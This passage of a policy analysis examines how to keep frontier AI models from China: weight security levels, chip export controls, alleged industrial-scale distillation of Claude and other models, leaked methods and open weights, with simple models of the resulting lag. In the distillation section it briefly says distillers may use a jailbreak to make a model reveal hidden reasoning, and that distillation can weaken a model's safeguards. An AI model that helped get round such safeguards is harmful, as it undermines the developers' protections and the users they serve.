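Brundage replies that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights and accept that much else will leak. Weights are harder to leak than research ideas, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two but can't memorize a trillion numbers. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers at the company that made it, can work through a restricted interface without access to the weights. Developers could therefore keep the weights in a heavily secured system that lets only questions and answers through.

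He gives two examples of organisations that protect valuable things while keeping them available. Governments have kept nuclear weapons ready for use for decades without terrorists getting hold of one. Companies that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief, even though billions of people rely on those keys.

Both comparisons make AI developers' task look easier than it is. Nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage, and a secret key is small enough to stay inside one sealed device that does a single simple job. A frontier model has to run on many chips at once, and its weights keep changing during training. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or shielded while a chip works on it, was not yet ready for full-sized models when he wrote. His examples are better evidence that finished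 models can be protected than that models still in training can be.

By Brundage's test, security succeeds if stealing a model costs much more than recreating it. Even SL5 might fail that test, because RAND's largest class of operation costs up to $1 billion, while Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in a single quarter. A state that can't buy enough chips to train its own model would gain even more from theft.

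A better reason to try is that stronger security reduces the number of operations that could succeed. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, and a developer at SL3 is exposed to them. A developer at SL4 could stop most of them, so attackers would need something closer to an SL5 operation, which is so large that no state can run many at once. Reaching SL4 would therefore be worthwhile even if SL5 proved impossible.

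Karnofsky has a different objection. He still considers weight security extremely important, but he isn't sure it deserves priority over other kinds of security. Anthropic worked hard to limit outgoing data, and he worries that it neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. This concern is reasonable for a company that also has to protect its customers' data and its research. But if the aim is to preserve the American lead, one reason to prioritize weights is that a developer might actually manage to keep them secret.

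### Who pays and who loses

A developer that strengthens its security bears all of the expense and the delay to its research, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, including rival American companies and anyone the thief attacks with the stolen model. The developer might not even lose customers, because a Chinese intelligence service is unlikely to sell them the model. Brundage adds that the developer's reputation doesn't suffer either if the public never learns of the theft.

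Competition makes this worse. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic argues that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down for the sake of safeguards and others did not. The company's earlier policy would have required very costly measures once a model reached a certain level of ability, which gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

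If only one developer improves its security, the country also gains little, because a thief can steal from whichever company is easiest to rob. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three American developers have equally good models and that each has a 30 per cent chance a year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 66 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the national risk falls only to 53 per cent. It falls to 37 per cent if two companies do so and to 14 per cent if all three do. The first company to act reduces the national risk least and may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

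A legal requirement for every frontier developer would solve that problem. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and lending specialists. Brundage wants it to fund research into shared tools, since a company that develops a good defence gets only part of the benefit.

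So far, governments have mostly asked for information or offered guidance. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of security. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft recommendations in response, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Speakers at a workshop in July presented a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's plan for SL5, according to NIST's agenda (2026).

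The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the US government does not class data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency has the job of leading the national response to an attack on one. The Diffusion framework would have made weight security a condition for some large data centres abroad, but the government abandoned it without ever enforcing it.

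### What this means for chip controls now

American officials should assume that China could steal a frontier model if it made this a high enough priority. Chip controls probably add two to four months to the lag. On the earlier figures, they would keep about 70 per cent of that effect, or one and a half to three months, if China stole one model a year, and little of it if China stole a new model every three months.

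How often a state can steal models depends largely on whether it can stay inside a developer's systems. An unnoticed intruder can copy each new model without breaking in again, but a developer that finds the intruder and closes the way in can limit the state to one theft. Finding intruders quickly may therefore matter as much for preserving the effect of chip controls as keeping them out.

Chip controls also change what a thief is likely to want. The November 2026 limits on rented chips give Chinese developers more reason to steal a model they would struggle to train, but leave them fewer chips to run it on. The shortage would hardly affect a small team of hackers running the stolen model.

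A thief may be able to use some secrets without running a model. On 2 December, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data, Faisal reports. A description of such a discovery could be a few pages long. Neither chip controls nor limits on outgoing data would do much to stop a spy from taking it.

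## Routes that neither policy closes

Even if Chinese developers could get no restricted chips and no spy could copy an American model's weights, those developers could still train their models on the answers that American models give to customers, learn American methods, and download any weights that others publish.

### How distillation works in practice

A developer that wants to distil a rival's hosted model sends it a large set of prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The best answers include the rival model's reasoning, from which the developer's model can learn how to work a problem out. American companies hide much of this reasoning, so the developer may use a jailbreak to make the rival model write it out.

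A developer that uses distillation still has to do most of the training itself. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation, though it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

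American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic restricts access from China. Distillers get around these restrictions by buying access from resellers. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes one, Chatfire, that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Another, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use for its service. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

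### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes the figure.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
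| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

OpenAI told the House committee that most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

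The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's cybersecurity agency) published on 8 September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

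The agencies describe in detail how the companies got access. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed any of this.

The agencies also don't measure how much better the Chinese models became, and they say distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper without saying by how much. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, long after DeepSeek had released both. Data from GPT-5 could have gone into later versions of V3, but it can't explain the models that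 surprised many people in January 2025.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off for nearly three of the five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot collected the data too late to get much out of it.

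Beijing rejected the accusations. The foreign ministry demanded that the United States stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times). American companies do distil, though mostly from their own models. The ministry's defence of the technique does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

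### How much distillation helps

The American figures leave little doubt that Chinese companies have distilled Claude on a large scale, but how much they benefited is much less certain. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, at least to a model the size of V4. That small number is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of distillation as the core of DeepSeek's strategy, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American companies.

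Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best public attempt to measure the effect. It draws partly on evidence from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller Qwen models on answers from its R1 model.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
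| Qwen student | 14 billion | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smaller student models kept most of R1's ability at easier mathematics but lost much of its ability at science, so testing on only a few benchmarks can make distillation look more powerful than it is. Epoch AI also considers Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods behind Olmo 3, so the sixfold saving in tokens is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

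The compute used to answer the prompts accounts for very little of this saving. On the earlier assumptions, 100 H100s running a model the size of Kimi K3 could produce 100 billion tokens in 39 days, using about 3 per cent as many chip-hours as DeepSeek V3's final training run. The distiller benefits mainly because the answers come from a model it could not have trained itself.

It is harder to say how many months distillation saves Chinese developers. The earlier formula puts them 11 months behind if they have a fifth of the compute, but the actual lag is about seven months. Distillation would explain the whole difference if it had the same effect as 1.8 times as much compute. If it had the same effect as three times as much, the formula would give a lag of only 3.5 months. So either several-fold compute savings are too optimistic for a whole model, or something else, such as a shortage of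 money, is holding Chinese developers back. If distillation does account for the four-month difference, it shortens the lag by about as much as chip controls lengthen it. Lambert would distrust that comparison, since he doubts that anyone can easily express the benefit of distillation in months.

Distillation also seems to be losing importance. Developers increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training favours whatever worked. Most of the compute goes on generating the attempts, which the student model has to make itself. Lambert says that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, also says that the big improvements come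 from reinforcement learning. Chip controls therefore limit what a company can do with distilled data, and will limit it more as reinforcement learning grows.

### Whether American companies can stop it

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Secrecy helps because a distiller who knew could switch accounts. But a company that runs a large test or has thousands of employees using Claude can look much like a distiller, and may wonder whether it is getting worse answers too. Toner warns that some defences could make American products less competitive or take resources away from other important threats.

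Punishment could work better in principle. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a leading company and a smaller competitor that distils from it, and shows that a large enough penalty always deters the competitor if the authorities can detect distillation reliably. They often can't, so the penalty has to be much larger than the amount a company saves by distilling. For example, if a company expects to save $50 million and has a one in ten chance of being punished, the penalty has to be more than $500 million to deter it.

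Fining a company in Beijing is also hard. Just Security recommends first adding the distillers to the Entity List, and moving on to financial sanctions if that fails. Listing would require suppliers to get a licence to provide the distillers with American technology, with a presumption of refusal. The threat of losing access to chips deters companies best when they expect to be able to buy chips legally, so it has little force if the government already denies them nearly everything.

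Even a complete shutdown might not hold Chinese developers back for long. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* says they could pay Chinese experts to write the same kind of data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, more severe for independent companies such as Moonshot than for big ones with their own sources of data. American developers could go further and sell their best models only to selected customers, but they would lose much of their market. The June order on Mythos and Fable showed that such a restriction can cut off many legitimate users.

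### Methods that leak

Methods are harder to guard than weights, partly because they take little text to describe. A limit on outgoing data that would stretch the theft of a model the size of Kimi K3 to 41 years would let a page of text out in about three seconds. A developer can also confine weights to one system, but it has to let its researchers discuss methods with each other.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such insights and propose five levels of security for protecting the insights, which match RAND's levels for weights. A developer has to secure its weights first and then add other measures. The experts they consulted thought that using people to spy and exploiting careless staff or procedures were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

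Their main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. The first two levels require little more than good industry practice, and the third adds programmes to catch disloyal insiders. At the top two levels, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and communications. That would probably slow research more than guarding weights would, because most researchers can work without direct access to the weights but need to know what their colleagues have tried.

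Known cases suggest this kind of theft is easier than stealing a frontier model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as technology chief of a Chinese start-up. Toner says much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. She also mentions an April breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training advanced models.

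Once a company shows that something is possible, rivals know it is worth trying, and they may not need to steal anything to do it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Many researchers also change employers and take what they know with them.

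Better methods weaken chip controls by making any fixed amount of compute more useful, even if everyone gets the methods at the same time. The November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s in one data centre without a licence. If methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, in two years those chips will be able to do what would take 6,000 today. The Commerce Department would have to lower the threshold steadily to keep the same ability out of reach.

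A leak can also take away a lead in methods. Six months of progress in methods at the historical pace is worth 0.75 doublings of compute. If each doubling is worth the 3 to 4.8 months estimated earlier, keeping every new method secret for six months would add 2.3 to 3.6 months to the Chinese lag, about as much as chip controls probably add now. So Aschenbrenner was right to worry about methods as well as weights, although no company is likely to keep all its methods secret for that long.

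Knowing the method still isn't enough to match the leader. Epoch AI points out that a rival who learns how a model works on the day of its release has to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so the developer with more chips gains more from them.

### Weights that anyone can download

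Once a Chinese developer such as Moonshot has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Chip controls can delay the developer's next model and may limit how many copies of the published one a user in China can run, but a user elsewhere can buy or rent the chips. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect a model that Moonshot itself trained.

These models are already widely used. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1 per cent two years earlier. Western companies also distil from Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling independently at first, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the supervised fine-tuning. A distiller that lost access to Claude could still learn from a published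 model, whose developer may itself have learned from Claude.

If anyone can download a model about as good as the best American ones, guarding the American ones seems pointless. Grogan (2026) argues similarly about business in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, saying that open models have reached frontier performance and that training large models no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. Mishcon de Reya argues that closed weights "may buy time" but don't change the long-term outcome.

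Grogan exaggerates how close the open models are. They were four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026, and in July, months after he wrote, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at hacking. He relies partly on R1's reported training cost of under $6 million, which leaves out most of what DeepSeek must have spent.

Mishcon de Reya's point is harder to answer, but weight security is meant to delay access to a model, and how long a delay it can achieve depends on how far open models lag behind. Suppose an American developer uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good one seven months after the release. Someone who steals the American model on its first day could have it 11 months before an equally good one was free to download. A thief who waits until the release gains seven months, and one who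 waits another six gains only one. Developers should therefore concentrate their security on their newest models, especially unreleased ones, and can relax it as open models catch up.

The lag also varies between abilities. If Z.ai was right that its open model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, even perfect security could have protected that ability for only a few months.

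Publication can also make a theft worse. A Chinese company that obtained stolen weights could distil them into its own model and publish it, giving people around the world some of the stolen model's abilities. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safeguards, so the distilled model might be more likely than the original to help with an attack.

The US government has little influence over whether Chinese companies keep publishing their model weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta had made a similar move in the United States. If the leading Chinese developers did the same, guarding American weights would become more valuable, though neither chip controls nor weight security would have caused the change.

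### A third route in the race

In the earlier example, a rival could build a model or steal one, and chip controls and weight security together delayed the rival by 12 months. We now add a third route, which covers distillation and leaked methods and also has an invented rate of 1.0 a year. We assume for now that neither policy affects it.

| Policies in place | Sum of the three rates | Expected wait | Gain | Gain with only two routes |
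|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 4.8 months | | |
| Chip controls | 2.0 | 6.0 months | 1.2 months | 4 months |
| Weight security | 2.1 | 5.7 months | 0.9 months | 2.9 months |
| Both | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 2.7 months | 12 months |

The two policies are still complements, because their joint gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains, 2.1 months. But the joint gain is now less than a quarter of what it was. Even if the policies stopped all building and all theft, the average wait would be only 12 months, because the third route would still be open.

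Completely closing the third route, with no other policy in place, would lengthen the wait from 4.8 months to 8. That 3.2-month gain is larger than the other two policies provide together. Halving the rate is a more realistic goal. On its own, this would add 1.2 months, the same as chip controls. With the other two policies already in place, it would add 3.4 months and bring the wait to 10.9.

In this model, cutting any route's rate by a given amount has the same effect, so a government should start with the measure that cuts the total rate most for its cost. The last measure adopted will appear to gain the most time, but only because the earlier ones have already slowed the rival.

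Distillers also need chips. If the example allows for this by having chip controls cut the third rate from 1.0 to 0.75, the controls alone gain 2.1 months instead of 1.2, and the wait with both policies rises to 8.9 months. Chip controls therefore slow more than one route, which is a good reason to put them first. Cheap measures against distillation and careless leaks should come next, because American companies have found large-scale distillation, whereas there is no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights. Companies could begin checking customers' identities and sharing lists of suspicious accounts within weeks.

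Developers can't leave weight security until last, however, because the buildings and hardware for the top levels take years to prepare. A rival that can no longer distil also has more reason to steal. Suppose, with both other policies in place, halving the third route pushed the rate of theft from 0.1 back up to 0.3. The wait would then be 9.2 months instead of 10.9, and half the gain from restricting distillation would be gone.
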